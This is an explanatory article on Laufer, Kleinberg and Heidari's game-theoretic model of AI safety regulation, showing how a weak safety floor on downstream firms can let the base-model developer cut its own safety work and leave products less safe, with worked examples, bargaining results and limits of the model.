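# Benjamin Laufer on how weak AI safety regulation can backfire

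## What question did Laufer and his co-authors ask, and how does their model work?

Many AI products are made by at least two companies. One trains a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and another adapts it for a particular market, such as medicine, law or customer service. A government that wants the finished product to be safe has to decide which company to hold to a safety standard. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, to study this problem. They modelled two companies that work on a product in sequence under a regulator's minimum safety standards, and calculated how each would respond to a standard on itself or on the other. Their best-known result is that a weak standard aimed mainly at the second company can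 leave the product less safe than no standard would.

There are decent arguments for regulating either company. The adapting firm handles the product last and knows how customers will use it. The firm that built the base model made earlier choices that carry over into every product built on it. Laufer and colleagues point out that regulating only the builder could leave companies free to sell the model for dangerous uses, while regulating only the adapting firms puts the burden on smaller companies and may miss the firms with the most influence over the technology.

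In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published in Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company whose software summarises doctors' clinical notes. The builder of the underlying model decides on training, general evaluation, safeguards and documentation. The medical software company decides on clinical validation, fine-tuning (further training for the task at hand), human review and error monitoring. Neither can easily do the other's job, because the builder cannot foresee every clinical use and the software company will struggle to find flaws it inherited from the base model. Laufer complains that people in the policy debate ask which company is best placed to prevent harm, but forget that a rule on one company changes the other's incentives.

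Laufer did this work as a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City, and is now a senior applied scientist at Microsoft (Microsoft, *Benjamin Laufer*). His co-authors are Jon Kleinberg, a Cornell computer scientist who was one of his two doctoral advisers (Stanford Data Science, *Benjamin Laufer*), and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University. They posted the paper as a preprint in March 2025. EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms, accepted a revised version (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, June 2025) for its 2025 meeting. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the work on 20 July 2026, and the news site Gizmodo covered it the next day in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026).

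The simplified game that opens the March preprint is the better introduction to the model. In it, firms can invest only in safety, and a reader can solve it by hand. The June revision drops this game and proves the main results for a fuller one, in which firms can invest in both safety and performance.

### The model without a regulator

The two firms need names. The general-purpose developer, G, builds the base model and moves first. The downstream firm, D, adapts the model for one market and moves second. (The papers call them the generalist and the domain specialist.)

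Both firms come from an earlier model in *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), which appeared at the ACM Web Conference in 2024. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari asked how G and D would divide the work and the money without a regulator. The technology in that model has one attribute, performance, and better performance brings in more revenue. The firms first bargain over δ (delta), the fraction of the product's revenue that goes to G. Then G pays to bring the product up to some level of performance, and D pays to improve it further. In the paper's example, the firms agree that G gets 80% of the revenue and D gets 20%. G builds performance to 21, D raises it to 25, and the product earns 25, of which G receives 20 and D receives 5. Each firm pays its own costs out of its share.

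The bargain has to come first because neither firm can decide how much to spend until it knows what it will get back. Some bargains are bad for both firms. If δ is close to zero, G has little reason to build anything, and D may then have such a poor base to work from that it would do better by giving G more of the revenue. Under fairly general conditions, the sensible bargains lie between the δ that D would choose if it could set the terms and the δ that G would choose. Outside that range, both firms gain by moving towards it. Laufer and colleagues also found that the firms can end up sharing revenue even when one has much higher costs than the other, since D can always threaten to walk away from the deal.

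Their finding most relevant to regulation concerns the downstream firms that could adapt a general-purpose model. Each firm falls into one of three groups: contributors put in their own effort before selling the product, free-riders sell the model as they received it, and abstainers never bring it to their market. For a broad range of cost and revenue functions, the level and slope of a firm's costs and revenue are enough to predict which group it will join.

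The 2025 paper adds safety as an attribute separate from performance, because a regulator often wants to push a technology in a direction other than the most profitable one. It also lets the regulator set a safety floor, a minimum level of safety that a firm's work must reach. In *Fine-Tuning Games* the free-rider is always a downstream firm, but in the 2025 paper a weak floor can allow G to free-ride too.

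### The order of play

The game with regulation runs in five steps.

1. The regulator announces two floors, θ_G for the developer's model and θ_D for the finished product. A floor of zero amounts to no rule.
2. G and D settle the revenue share δ.
3. G either abstains or pays to build the base model, which must reach at least θ_G.
4. D sees what G has built, and either abstains or pays to build on it, up to at least θ_D.
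5. The product earns its revenue. G takes the fraction δ and D takes the rest.

If either firm abstains, there is no product and both get nothing. The floors are set outside the model rather than chosen by a strategic regulator, and Laufer and his co-authors work out what happens under each possible pair. The model assumes penalties strict enough to rule out missing a floor, so a firm can only comply or stay out.

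In step 2, the firms may bargain over δ once they know the floors, or they may take a fixed δ as given. Laufer and colleagues analyse both cases.

They compare G's investment to a base camp on a mountain. G decides how high to pitch the camp, and D climbs on from there. In their example with several downstream firms, one each in healthcare, law and finance, all the firms start from the same camp and finish at different heights. Most of the analysis has a single D. In the model, D can add to the safety of what it receives but cannot reduce it, so a safety floor imposed only on G also guarantees at least that much safety in the finished product.

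### What each firm earns

In the simple version, with safety as the only attribute, the payoffs are:

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

U_G and U_D are the two firms' profits. β₀ (beta) is the safety of the model when G hands it over, and β₁ is the safety of the finished product. Buyers pay r for each unit of safety, so total revenue is rβ₁. The numbers c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for G and for D. Safety is a single score, with no natural unit, that stands in for every kind of harm a developer might spend money to prevent.

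Two features of these formulas matter later. Revenue depends only on β₁, so buyers do not care which firm made the product safe. And each firm's costs rise with the square of the distance it covers. With c₀ = 1, G pays 0.01 to go from 0 to 0.1 but 0.09 to go from 0.4 to 0.5. D's costs depend only on the distance from β₀ to β₁, so its first steps are cheap however far G has already gone. Sharing the work is therefore cheaper in this model than leaving most of it to one firm. If both cost coefficients are 1, a single firm that took the product to 0.5 alone would pay 0.25, while two firms that each covered half the distance would pay 0.125 between them.

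To predict what the firms do, Laufer and colleagues look for a subgame perfect equilibrium. This is a pair of plans in which each firm does the best it can for itself at every point where it has a choice, including points the game never reaches. This rules out plans that depend on a threat or promise a firm would not want to carry out when the time came. Such an equilibrium can be found by backward induction, which starts with the last mover and works out its best choice in every situation it might face, then steps back to the earlier mover, which chooses knowing how the last mover will respond.

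### The unregulated market, worked through

In an example where c₀ = c₁ = r = 1 and δ = 0.5, safety costs both firms the same and they split revenue evenly. Neither faces a floor.

The solution starts with D's choice because D moves last. Each extra unit of safety brings D half a unit of revenue. Once D has added an amount s, more safety costs 2s per unit. D keeps adding safety until this cost equals the extra revenue, at s = 0.25. D adds this same amount whatever β₀ it receives from G.

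Because G knows this, it can treat final safety as β₀ + 0.25, so its profit is 0.5(β₀ + 0.25) − β₀². The same comparison of revenue with cost shows that this profit is highest at β₀ = 0.25. Final safety is then 0.50, the unregulated level for this market. Revenue is also 0.50, and each firm receives half of it, 0.25, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

The formulas also give the outcomes if G had chosen differently and D had responded in its own best interest:

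| Safety after G (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | G's profit | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.1650 | 0.1125 |
| **0.25** | **0.50** | **0.1875** | **0.1875** |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.1650 | 0.2625 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |

D's profit rises with each row of the table, so D would like G to do more, but it has no way to make that happen. If D threatened to abstain unless G delivered a model with safety of 0.50, G could ignore the threat. Subgame perfection excludes such bluffs because D would be better off not carrying them out. Even if G invested nothing in safety, D would make 0.0625 by adapting and selling the model, and nothing by staying out.

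In general, G builds safety to β₀ = δr/2c₀, and D then adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁. When the two firms have equal costs, total safety doesn't depend on δ. With the other numbers as above, final safety is 0.50 whether G takes half the revenue or 80% of it, but at δ = 0.8, G builds to 0.40 and D adds only 0.10. The uneven split also lowers combined profit, from 0.375 to 0.33. Firms that bargained to maximise their combined profit would settle on δ = 0.5.

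### Safety and performance together

In the fuller game, each firm chooses an amount of performance and an amount of safety, and buyers pay for both. The order of play stays the same, and the floors still apply only to safety.

The new element is an interaction between the two costs. If a firm adds x of performance and y of safety, and each costs the same as before, it pays x² + y² + 2cxy, where c measures how much investing in one raises the cost of the other. Laufer and colleagues distinguish three cases. Costs are separable when c is zero and investing in safety doesn't affect the cost of performance. They are complementary when c is negative and work on one attribute makes the other cheaper, as might happen if cleaner training data improved both. They interfere when c is positive, as might happen if the filters that stop a medical chatbot from giving dangerous advice also made it harder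 to give useful advice.

The interaction can change the unregulated safety level substantially. With the same even revenue split, and buyers paying 1 for a unit of either attribute, final safety is 0.50 when costs are separable, as before. The equilibrium formulas put it at about 0.33 when c is 0.5 and at 1.00 when c is −0.5. When c is below 1, both firms invest in both attributes. Above 1, investing in both becomes so expensive that each firm does better to pick one, and without a floor the product may end up with no safety investment.

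With separable costs and no floors, the fuller game is the simple game played twice, once for each attribute. G brings safety to 0.25 and D brings it to 0.50, performance reaches the same levels, and each firm earns 0.375, twice what it earned in the simple game. A floor on safety breaks the symmetry between the two attributes, because D can pay for compliance out of what it earns on performance.

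## How can a weak rule on downstream firms make a product less safe?

A safety floor backfires when it makes the finished product less safe than it would be with no floor. Laufer and colleagues show that only a weak floor can do this, which they define as one at or below the safety level firms would reach without regulation. Whether a floor is weak therefore depends on the market. A floor of 0.45 is weak in the example above, where the firms reach 0.50 on their own, but it would be strong if buyers cared less about safety and the firms reached only 0.40.

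A weak floor can make a product less safe even though the firms already meet it. A regulator might choose one on purpose, to write ordinary good practice into law without burdening anyone, but a floor on the finished product changes what happens when G does less safety work. With no floor, D adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so any safety that G leaves out is missing from the final product, and G loses revenue on all of it. With a floor, D has to bring the product up to standard however little G has done, or give up the sale. G can therefore skip the work and leave it to D. D then adds only enough safety to reach the floor (minimal compliance), which is lower than the level the two firms used to reach.

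In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer compares this to a food safety law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. The suppliers know the restaurants will check the food, so they have a reason to relax their own quality control. The analogy explains why safety work might move from suppliers to restaurants. A numerical example helps show why the total can fall.

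### A floor of 0.49

In the March preprint, Laufer and colleagues prove that regulation can backfire with a floor of 0.49 on the finished product and no floor on G. They use the market from the earlier example, and the simplest version also keeps the even revenue split.

If G carries on as before and builds safety to 0.25, D adds another 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50, above the floor of 0.49. G earns 0.1875, the same as without a rule. If G instead does nothing for safety, D would like to stop at 0.25 but must reach 0.49 to sell the product. Getting there from zero costs D 0.49², or 0.2401, and its half of the revenue is 0.245. D complies because the resulting profit of 0.0049 is better than the zero it would get by staying out. G collects the other 0.245 and has no safety costs.

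| | No floor | Floor of 0.49 on D |
|---|---|---|
| Safety added by G | 0.25 | 0 |
| Safety added by D | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| **Final safety** | **0.50** | **0.49** |
| G's profit | 0.1875 | 0.2450 |
| D's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 |
| Combined profit | 0.3750 | 0.2499 |

D adds 0.24 more safety than before and G adds 0.25 less, so the product is slightly less safe even though D's safety spending almost quadruples, from 0.0625 to 0.2401. An inspector who looked only at D would probably think the rule was working well.

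Most of D's loss is waste, because the firms no longer share the work. Together they now spend about 0.24 on a product that is less safe than the one they used to make for 0.125.

### Which floors backfire

A drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but lower floors in the same market reduce safety more. If G does nothing and D complies with a floor of θ_D, G earns 0.5θ_D, compared with 0.1875 if G keeps to its old plan. G therefore earns more by doing nothing once θ_D passes 0.375.

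Floors below 0.375 therefore change nothing. G would lose too much revenue by letting the product's safety fall that far, so it keeps building to 0.25 and the product stays at 0.50. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 backfire by lowering final safety to the floor. The worst case is a floor just above 0.375, which cuts safety by a quarter. Floors above 0.50 cannot backfire, since any product that D can lawfully sell is safer than the unregulated one. However, a high enough floor would make the firms abandon the product. The 0.375 cut-off is calculated from the formulas in the March preprint, where Laufer and colleagues show the range in charts.

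If a regulator slowly raised the floor on D from zero, nothing would change until the floor reached 0.375. G would then abandon its safety work all at once, and the product's safety would fall from 0.50 to 0.375. Raising the floor further would make the product safer again, but safety would not return to its original level until the floor reached 0.50.

The drop is sudden because, once the product only just meets the safety floor, D has to make up for anything G leaves out, so G loses no revenue by doing less. G keeps cutting its safety work until it does none or until D is about to abandon the deal.

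The range depends on how the firms split the revenue. Laufer and colleagues found that it is narrower, and the loss of safety smaller, when G's share is small. With the other numbers unchanged, their formulas give these results:

| G's revenue share (δ) | Safety added by G, no floor | Lowest floor that backfires | Largest fall in final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.438 | 12.5% |
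| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 25% |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.304 | 39% |

Without a floor, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50 in every row. When G gets a tenth of the revenue, it does very little for safety even without a floor, so it saves very little by stopping. In this market, stopping saves G δ²/4, where δ is its share of revenue, while each unit of lost safety costs it δ in revenue. Halving G's share therefore cuts the saving to a quarter, but cuts the revenue lost per unit of safety only to a half.

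At δ = 0.80, D's share is so small that D would stay out of the market if G did nothing. At the lowest floor that backfires, G has to build to about 0.06 to keep D in the market, down from 0.40. The range of floors that backfire is widest when G's share is about 0.9. Beyond that it narrows, because D has so little revenue that G must do most of the building itself.

### Why some floor always backfires

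Laufer and colleagues prove in the March preprint that, for any δ strictly between 0 and 1, at least one weak floor on D backfires in the safety-only game with quadratic costs.

A floor at or above the unregulated level can't backfire, so the proof only has to consider lower floors. Under a lower floor, the firms' old plan is still legal. G already preferred it to every other plan in which D chooses to go beyond the floor, because all of those plans were open to G before the rule existed. The rule adds only plans in which D stops exactly at the floor. Whether it backfires therefore depends on whether G earns more from D's minimal compliance than from the old plan.

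A floor set just below the unregulated safety level always makes the product less safe. Suppose the floor is a small amount ε below that level, and G cuts its own safety work by 2ε. If D added only its usual amount, the product would end up 2ε below the old level and ε short of the floor. The rule makes D add the missing ε, so the product ends up only ε less safe than before, even though G cut 2ε.

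At G's old level of investment, the last unit of safety cost G as much as it earned, δr. If that unit had cost less, G would have built more. Contributing 2ε less safety therefore saves G about 2δrε, while the product's lower safety reduces G's revenue by δrε. G gains about δrε, or exactly δrε − 4c₀ε², which is positive whenever ε is small enough.

In the example, ε is 0.01 when the floor is 0.49. If G cuts its work from 0.25 to 0.23, its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.1921. This proves that G will abandon the old plan, though G would earn even more, 0.245, by cutting its work to zero.

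The argument depends on both firms sharing the revenue. Without a share, G would have no safety work to cut and D would have no reason to comply.

The theorem has a misprint in both the June revision and the PNAS article. Laufer and colleagues state that the floor β₀ − ε backfires, which is just below the level of G's own work. The argument requires β₁ − ε, just below the level of the finished product, and the proof in the appendix does place the floor close to β₁. As printed, the theorem would be false in the example, where a floor just under 0.25 has no effect on either firm.

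The result probably doesn't require quadratic costs. Laufer and colleagues expect almost the same proof to work when costs rise with any higher power of the distance covered. They think the result may also extend to other kinds of cost function, but they haven't proved it.

### When firms also invest in performance

The theorem in the June revision and in PNAS covers the fuller game. Some floor on D backfires in every game with quadratic costs where, without a floor, both firms would put money into both attributes. Laufer and colleagues guarantee this with a limit on how much the two kinds of work get in each other's way. For each firm, the interaction term c must satisfy:

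c < min( √(c_α c_β), c_α r_β / r_α, c_β r_α / r_β )

Here c_α and c_β are the firm's cost coefficients for performance and safety, and r_α and r_β are the prices buyers pay for a unit of each. If all four equal 1, c must be below 1, as before. If buyers instead pay half as much for safety as for performance, c must be below 0.5. With more interference than that, the unregulated product may have no safety for a floor to reduce. Separable and complementary costs always meet the condition.

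When the costs are separable, revenue is split evenly, and all the costs and prices equal 1, the range in the fuller game is the same as before, 0.375 to 0.50. Under a floor of 0.49, D still makes almost nothing on safety, but it earns 0.1875 on performance, so it is in no danger of leaving the market.

The interaction between safety work and performance work, c, shifts both the unregulated safety level and the range of floors that backfire. Floors between 0.25 and 0.33 backfire at c = 0.5, and floors between 0.75 and 1.00 backfire at c = −0.5. In each case, the worst floor reduces the product's safety by a quarter. When safety work makes performance work cheaper, as at c = −0.5, a floor that backfires also lowers performance. For example, a floor of 0.80 reduces performance from 1.00 in the unregulated market to 0.90.

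The range also narrows as buyers value safety less relative to performance. If costs are separable and the price of safety falls to half the price of performance, the unregulated safety level drops to 0.25. Floors between about 0.19 and 0.25 then backfire, a range half as wide as before. A regulator would be less likely to set a floor in this range by accident, but a rule is also more necessary in such a market because the firms would provide little safety on their own.

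Laufer and colleagues used a computer to solve the separable game with an even revenue split for 105,651 pairs of floors, one on G and one on D, in steps of 0.005. A region of these pairs leaves the product less safe than no regulation. Some of the pairs that backfire put a floor on G as well as D, but a floor on G alone never backfires. The region should be widest where G has no floor, since a floor on G limits how much safety work G can drop.

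The effect also appears in the paper's example with three downstream firms that all face the same floor. G lowers the safety of the base model, and all three products end up less safe than they would be without the rule.

### Why bargaining doesn't remove the effect

So far the revenue split, δ, has been fixed. If backfiring wastes so much money, one might expect the two firms to avoid it when they negotiate δ.

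The firms can recover most of the money. In the March preprint, Laufer and colleagues return to the safety-only game with the floor of 0.49 and let the firms choose the δ that maximizes their combined profit. That δ is 351/400, or about 0.88. G then builds safety to 0.245, and D adds the other 0.245.

G works harder when it gets more of the revenue, even though a larger share makes free-riding more tempting, because D, with only 12% of the revenue, would leave the market if it had to do all the work. G has to do half of it to keep D in. Sharing the work evenly raises combined profit to 0.37, close to the unregulated 0.375 and far above the 0.25 that the firms would make with an even revenue split under this floor. D only breaks even, so all of that profit goes to G.

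Final safety is still 0.49. The firms have found a cheaper way to reach the floor, but a revenue share doesn't require either firm to exceed it. G would return to its old plan only if the firms cut its share below 4%. D would then do nearly all the safety work, and combined profit would be only about 0.27.

A fairer bargain gives the same level of safety. The firms might choose δ to maximise the profit of the worse-off firm (the egalitarian rule) or the product of the two profits (the Nash rule). In this example, both rules give G about a quarter of the revenue and each firm a profit of about 0.125. G does no safety work, and D stops at 0.49.

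Bargaining can prevent the backfire at some of the lower floors. With a floor of 0.40 and an even split, G would free-ride and safety would fall to 0.40. But if the firms cut G's share to just under 40%, G does better by sticking to its old plan. Safety then stays at 0.50, and the firms' combined profit stays at about 0.37. By the preprint's formulas, firms that bargain for the highest combined profit narrow the range of floors that backfire from 0.375–0.50 to roughly 0.44–0.50. Above 0.44, the split needed to keep G to its old plan is so lopsided that the firms make more money by settling for the floor.

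Laufer and colleagues used simulations to test bargaining in the game with both safety and performance. They combined 98 values of δ with different pairs of floors, which gave 49,686 games, and applied three rules for choosing δ: highest combined profit, the egalitarian rule and the Nash rule. At least one pair of floors backfired under each rule. The floors on D were 0.05 apart, so only a few fell near the range where backfiring is possible. The simulation is therefore better evidence that backfiring can still happen under bargaining than of how large the effect is. Laufer and colleagues describe the backfiring cases they found as a narrow set with modest effects on safety.

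## Which placements of a rule raise safety, and why might firms welcome them?

Since bargaining doesn't reliably prevent backfiring, a regulator has to avoid it by choosing the right firms to regulate and the right floors. The choice makes a large difference even in the simplest market, where safety is the only attribute, both firms have the same costs and they split revenue evenly:

| Floors | Safety after G | Final safety | G's profit | D's profit | Combined profit |
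|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| 0.50 on G alone | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.4375 |
| 1.00 on D alone | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 | 0.414 |
| 0.50 on G, 1.00 on D | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Laufer and colleagues work out the first and last rows in the March preprint. The two middle rows come from putting those floors into the preprint's formulas.

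With a floor on G alone, D still adds its usual 0.25, but to a safer base model, so its profit rises at no extra cost. G spends four times as much on safety as it did without a rule and gets only half of the extra revenue. G would abandon the product if the floor were above about 0.68, so a rule on G alone can't raise final safety above about 0.93 in this market. Floors on D can raise it as high as 2.00 before the firms abandon the product.

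A strong floor on D alone does raise safety, and a floor of 1.00 doubles it, but G takes all the gains. Reaching 1.00 from nothing would cost D 1.00, and its share of the revenue is only 0.50. G therefore builds just enough safety to keep D in the market, about 0.29, and D spends its entire share on the rest. In the March preprint, Laufer and colleagues describe this kind of rule as a way for G to squeeze D. The formulas show that D makes no profit under any floor between 0.50 and 2.00 on it alone. G profits most from a floor of 1.125 on D, which earns it 0.42, more than twice its profit without regulation.

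With floors on both firms, the firms reach the same safety of 1.00 but spend 0.50 between them, compared with about 0.59 when only D has a floor, because they share the work equally. Combined profit is as high as it can be in this market. G still earns less than it would with a floor on D alone, so the two firms would disagree about which rule is better.

The example with downstream firms in healthcare, law and finance follows a similar pattern. A floor on G alone makes all three products slightly safer. When Laufer and colleagues add a floor on the downstream firms, the least safe product becomes even safer, and the rules don't backfire for any of the three.

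When safety work and performance work interfere so badly that each firm picks one, placement can also affect which firm works on performance. In the March preprint's simulations, a floor on G alone leads G to work on safety and D on performance. With a floor on D alone, they swap. If both firms have floors, neither can leave safety to the other, and they invest less in performance as the interference grows.

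### Weak floors on the developer

A weak floor on G alone never backfires, so the headline of Yildirim's Gizmodo article, that weak AI regulation is worse than none, is broader than the result. If G would have built to 0.25 anyway, a floor of 0.10 or 0.20 changes nothing. G can't use its own floor to pass work to D, because D still adds only 0.25.

But regulating both firms can make the product less safe if the floors are weak. Suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.10 for G and 0.45 for the finished product. If G cuts its work to 0.10, D has to add 0.35 to reach the product floor. Final safety then falls to 0.45, while G's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.215.

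A higher floor on G leaves less room for this. The preprint's formulas give the following ranges:

| Floor on G | Floors on D that backfire | Largest fall in final safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 to 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.10 | 0.395 to 0.50 | 21% |
| 0.20 | 0.455 to 0.50 | 9% |
| 0.25 | None | None |

The range disappears once the floor requires G to build to at least 0.25, the level it would choose without regulation. D would also add 0.25 without a rule, and a floor can only make it add more, so the product must reach at least 0.50.

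This result is useful to a regulator who wants only a modest rule. In the safety-only game with a fixed revenue split, the regulator can keep a rule from backfiring by requiring G to do at least as much as it would have done without the rule. The difficulty is knowing how much that is. If the regulator underestimates it and sets G's floor at 0.20, some floors on D will still backfire, but they will do less damage.

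### Why both firms can gain

Two floors can make both firms richer, even though a floor can only take options away from a firm. This is possible because each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only part of the revenue from it, so without the floors both firms do less than would be best for them jointly.

Suppose each firm can either add its usual 0.25 of safety or make a bigger effort and add 0.50. Their profits, with G's first, are:

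| | D adds 0.25 | D adds 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| **G adds 0.25** | 0.1875, 0.1875 | 0.3125, 0.125 |
| **G adds 0.50** | 0.125, 0.3125 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if both make the bigger effort than if neither does, but whatever one firm does, the other earns 0.0625 more by sticking to 0.25.

A promise between the firms wouldn't help. Laufer and colleagues suppose that the two firms agree before the game to do some extra safety work. D moves last and would earn more by going back to its usual amount. G expects this, so it breaks the agreement first.

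Floors of 0.50 on G and 1.00 on the finished product make the promise believable. G can build to 0.50 knowing that D must add the other 0.50 or lose the sale, and D receives a base model that already meets half the final requirement. The rule is a commitment device because it lets each firm rely on the other to make an investment that the other would otherwise skip.

Laufer and colleagues prove in the March preprint that some pair of floors benefits both firms in every safety-only game with quadratic costs, provided that both firms get some of the revenue. The floors are slightly above the unregulated levels:

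θ_G = β₀ + ε and θ_D = β₁ + 2ε

Here β₀ and β₁ are the safety levels without regulation, and ε is a small positive number. Each firm has to add ε more safety than before. At its old level, each firm had stopped where the cost of a little more safety equalled its own share of the extra revenue, so a small increase in its own work makes almost no difference to its profit. But it also gets a share of the revenue from the other firm's extra work, which it doesn't pay for. The changes in profit are:

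Change in U_G = δrε − c₀ε²

Change in U_D = (1 − δ)rε − c₁ε²

When ε is small, the squared terms are small enough that both changes are positive. In the example, setting ε to 0.05 gives floors of 0.30 and 0.60 and raises each firm's profit from 0.1875 to 0.21. The gain is largest when ε is 0.25, which gives the floors of 0.50 and 1.00 in the first table. It then shrinks, reaching zero when ε is 0.50 and the product's safety is 1.50, three times the unregulated level. In this market, the firms can therefore both benefit from floors that raise safety well above the unregulated level.

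An uneven revenue split narrows the range of rules that both firms would welcome, because the firm with the smaller share gains less from the other's work. If G took 80% of the revenue, regulation would leave D worse off once ε passed 0.20.

### When safety and performance interact

The June revision and the PNAS article extend the theorem to the game in which firms also invest in performance. The same pair of floors raises both firms' profits if each firm's interaction term c stays within the limit from the backfiring theorem, which now applies to both positive and negative values of c. For example, c must lie between −1 and 1 if all the costs and prices are 1, or between −0.5 and 0.5 if buyers pay half as much for safety as for performance.

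The upper limit exists because D may cut back on performance when it has to do more safety work. If safety and performance interfere badly enough, G loses more revenue from lower performance than it gains from higher safety. The lower limit concerns the opposite case, in which safety and performance strongly reinforce each other. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the market may then already give both firms enough reason to invest, so forcing them to do more might not raise their profits. A regulator might still want the floors for safety, but the firms wouldn't need them as a commitment device.

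This caution is probably unnecessary. The condition guarantees that both firms gain, but they can also gain without it. Suppose buyers pay half as much for safety as for performance and c is −0.8, well outside the limit of −0.5. With an even split and the other numbers equal to 1, the equilibrium formulas give each firm a profit of about 1.07 without regulation and 1.13 with floors where ε is 0.1. Both firms gain because the extra safety work makes performance work cheaper, so each firm also adds more performance, and the other firm shares the added revenue. The lower limit seems to come from an error in the June revision's proof, which gets the sign of the change in G's performance wrong.

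In bargaining simulations, Laufer and colleagues found that more pairs of floors benefited both firms than backfired. The simulations used separable costs and a single downstream firm, though, and competition between downstream firms could change the result.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies several competing firms. Safety work reduces the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. The provider does its safety work first, and each firm then negotiates a fee for access to its AI model. Tsoy found that minimum standards raised safety whether they applied to the provider or to the firms, and that weak standards didn't backfire. Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its lack of direct downstream competition and bargaining over fees. The two models differ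 in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters most.

Tsoy's results also cast some doubt on the idea that both firms need a rule to make them invest more in safety. The provider may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its safety work. But competition generally leads the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, so a floor that made them invest still more would be unlikely to solve a shared problem of underinvestment. Tsoy also found that strict standards reduce profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Very high floors reduce profits in the two-firm model too, so this finding is consistent with the theorem, but it is a reason not to assume that real firms would gain.

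### Why firms might ask for regulation

In the March preprint, Laufer and colleagues suggest that the commitment device may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation. Firms should want a rule that lets them rely on each other, and would even pay for it. In the example, floors of 0.50 and 1.00 raise the firms' combined profit by 0.125, or a third, so together they would pay up to that amount to have the floors. Laufer and colleagues kept the point about paying in the PNAS article but dropped the suggestion about real companies. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer says only that both firms were better off in some of the modelled settings.

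Established companies may also want rules because their smaller competitors would struggle to afford compliance. Yildirim reports that opponents of stricter AI rules accuse the other side of attempting regulatory capture, or bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The model can't be used to test this accusation because it has only one general-purpose developer, with no rival developer for a rule to burden. A company might ask for the same law whether it wanted a commitment device or wanted to hurt its competitors.

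In the model, G has a selfish reason to support regulation even when it is the only developer. It earns more from a strong floor on D alone than from floors on both firms, and it also gains from the weak floors that backfire. A developer's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule is good for safety or for downstream companies. A developer's request for a binding floor on its own work would be better evidence, because in the safety-only game with a fixed split, such a floor lowers G's profit unless D has to do more as well.

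Laufer and colleagues give an example from outside AI of companies backing a modest rule that suited them. California's Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, gave app-based drivers some minimum benefits, including guaranteed pay during rides, while classifying them as independent contractors instead of employees. The platforms spent record amounts campaigning for it. Laufer and colleagues cite a study estimating that drivers could still earn well below the state's minimum wage after expenses and waiting time. This looks more like companies limiting their obligations than two parties solving a prisoner's dilemma.

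The firms might not need a regulator if they could write a better contract. In the model, they can agree only on a fixed revenue share, and Laufer and colleagues note that more complex contracts might also raise their profits. For example, G and D could agree that D would forfeit its revenue if the product's safety fell below 1.00, and that G would pay a penalty if it delivered a base model below 0.50. This contract would have the same effect as the two floors, as long as a court could measure safety well enough to enforce it. A regulator would need to measure safety too, so the case for regulation as a commitment device depends on whether the regulator could enforce a standard more cheaply or reliably than the firms could through a contract. Buyers and others who might be harmed by the product take no part in that negotiation, so a contract that maximised the firms' profits could still leave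 the product less safe than the public would want.

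## How far do the results carry over to real AI laws?

Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure any existing law and can't settle whether governments should use liability, audits, taxes or something else. He wants people to ask of any proposed rule which companies have to meet the standard and what the other companies will do in response. Yildirim quotes him as saying that regulators need to consider "the whole supply chain, not just a single provider or entity".

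Some press coverage was less careful. The headlines of PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* (2026) and Gizmodo's article leave out both whom the rule targets and the special meaning of "weak", though Yildirim's article does explain the target. A reader without both details could cite the study against almost any modest AI law, including one that binds only the general-purpose developer.

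Laufer and colleagues use a model because, they argue, testing each kind of regulation in practice would be prohibitively difficult. That is reasonable, but their conclusions then depend on the model's assumptions, which don't all bias the results in the same direction.

### Assumptions about safety work

Firms in the model invest in safety only because buyers pay for it. If buyers paid nothing, the unregulated safety level would be zero, and no floor could lower it. A hospital will probably pay for a chatbot that doesn't mislead its patients, but it has much less reason to pay to stop a stranger from using the same base model to help make a weapon. Backfiring is therefore a bigger concern for harms to customers than for harms to everyone else.

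Firms also do safety work to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits, and some of these motives would remain under a rule on D. Suppose G gains an extra 0.5 for each unit of safety in its own model, whatever D does later, because people would blame G for flaws traced to it. In the safety-only example, with equal costs and an even revenue split, G would then build safety to 0.50 and the product would reach 0.75. Under a weak floor on D, G would cut its work to 0.25 instead of zero, and the worst floor would reduce safety by 17% instead of 25%. A liability rule that made G pay for flaws in its own model should work in much the same way, so the choice of legal tool matters, though the paper's model doesn't specify one.

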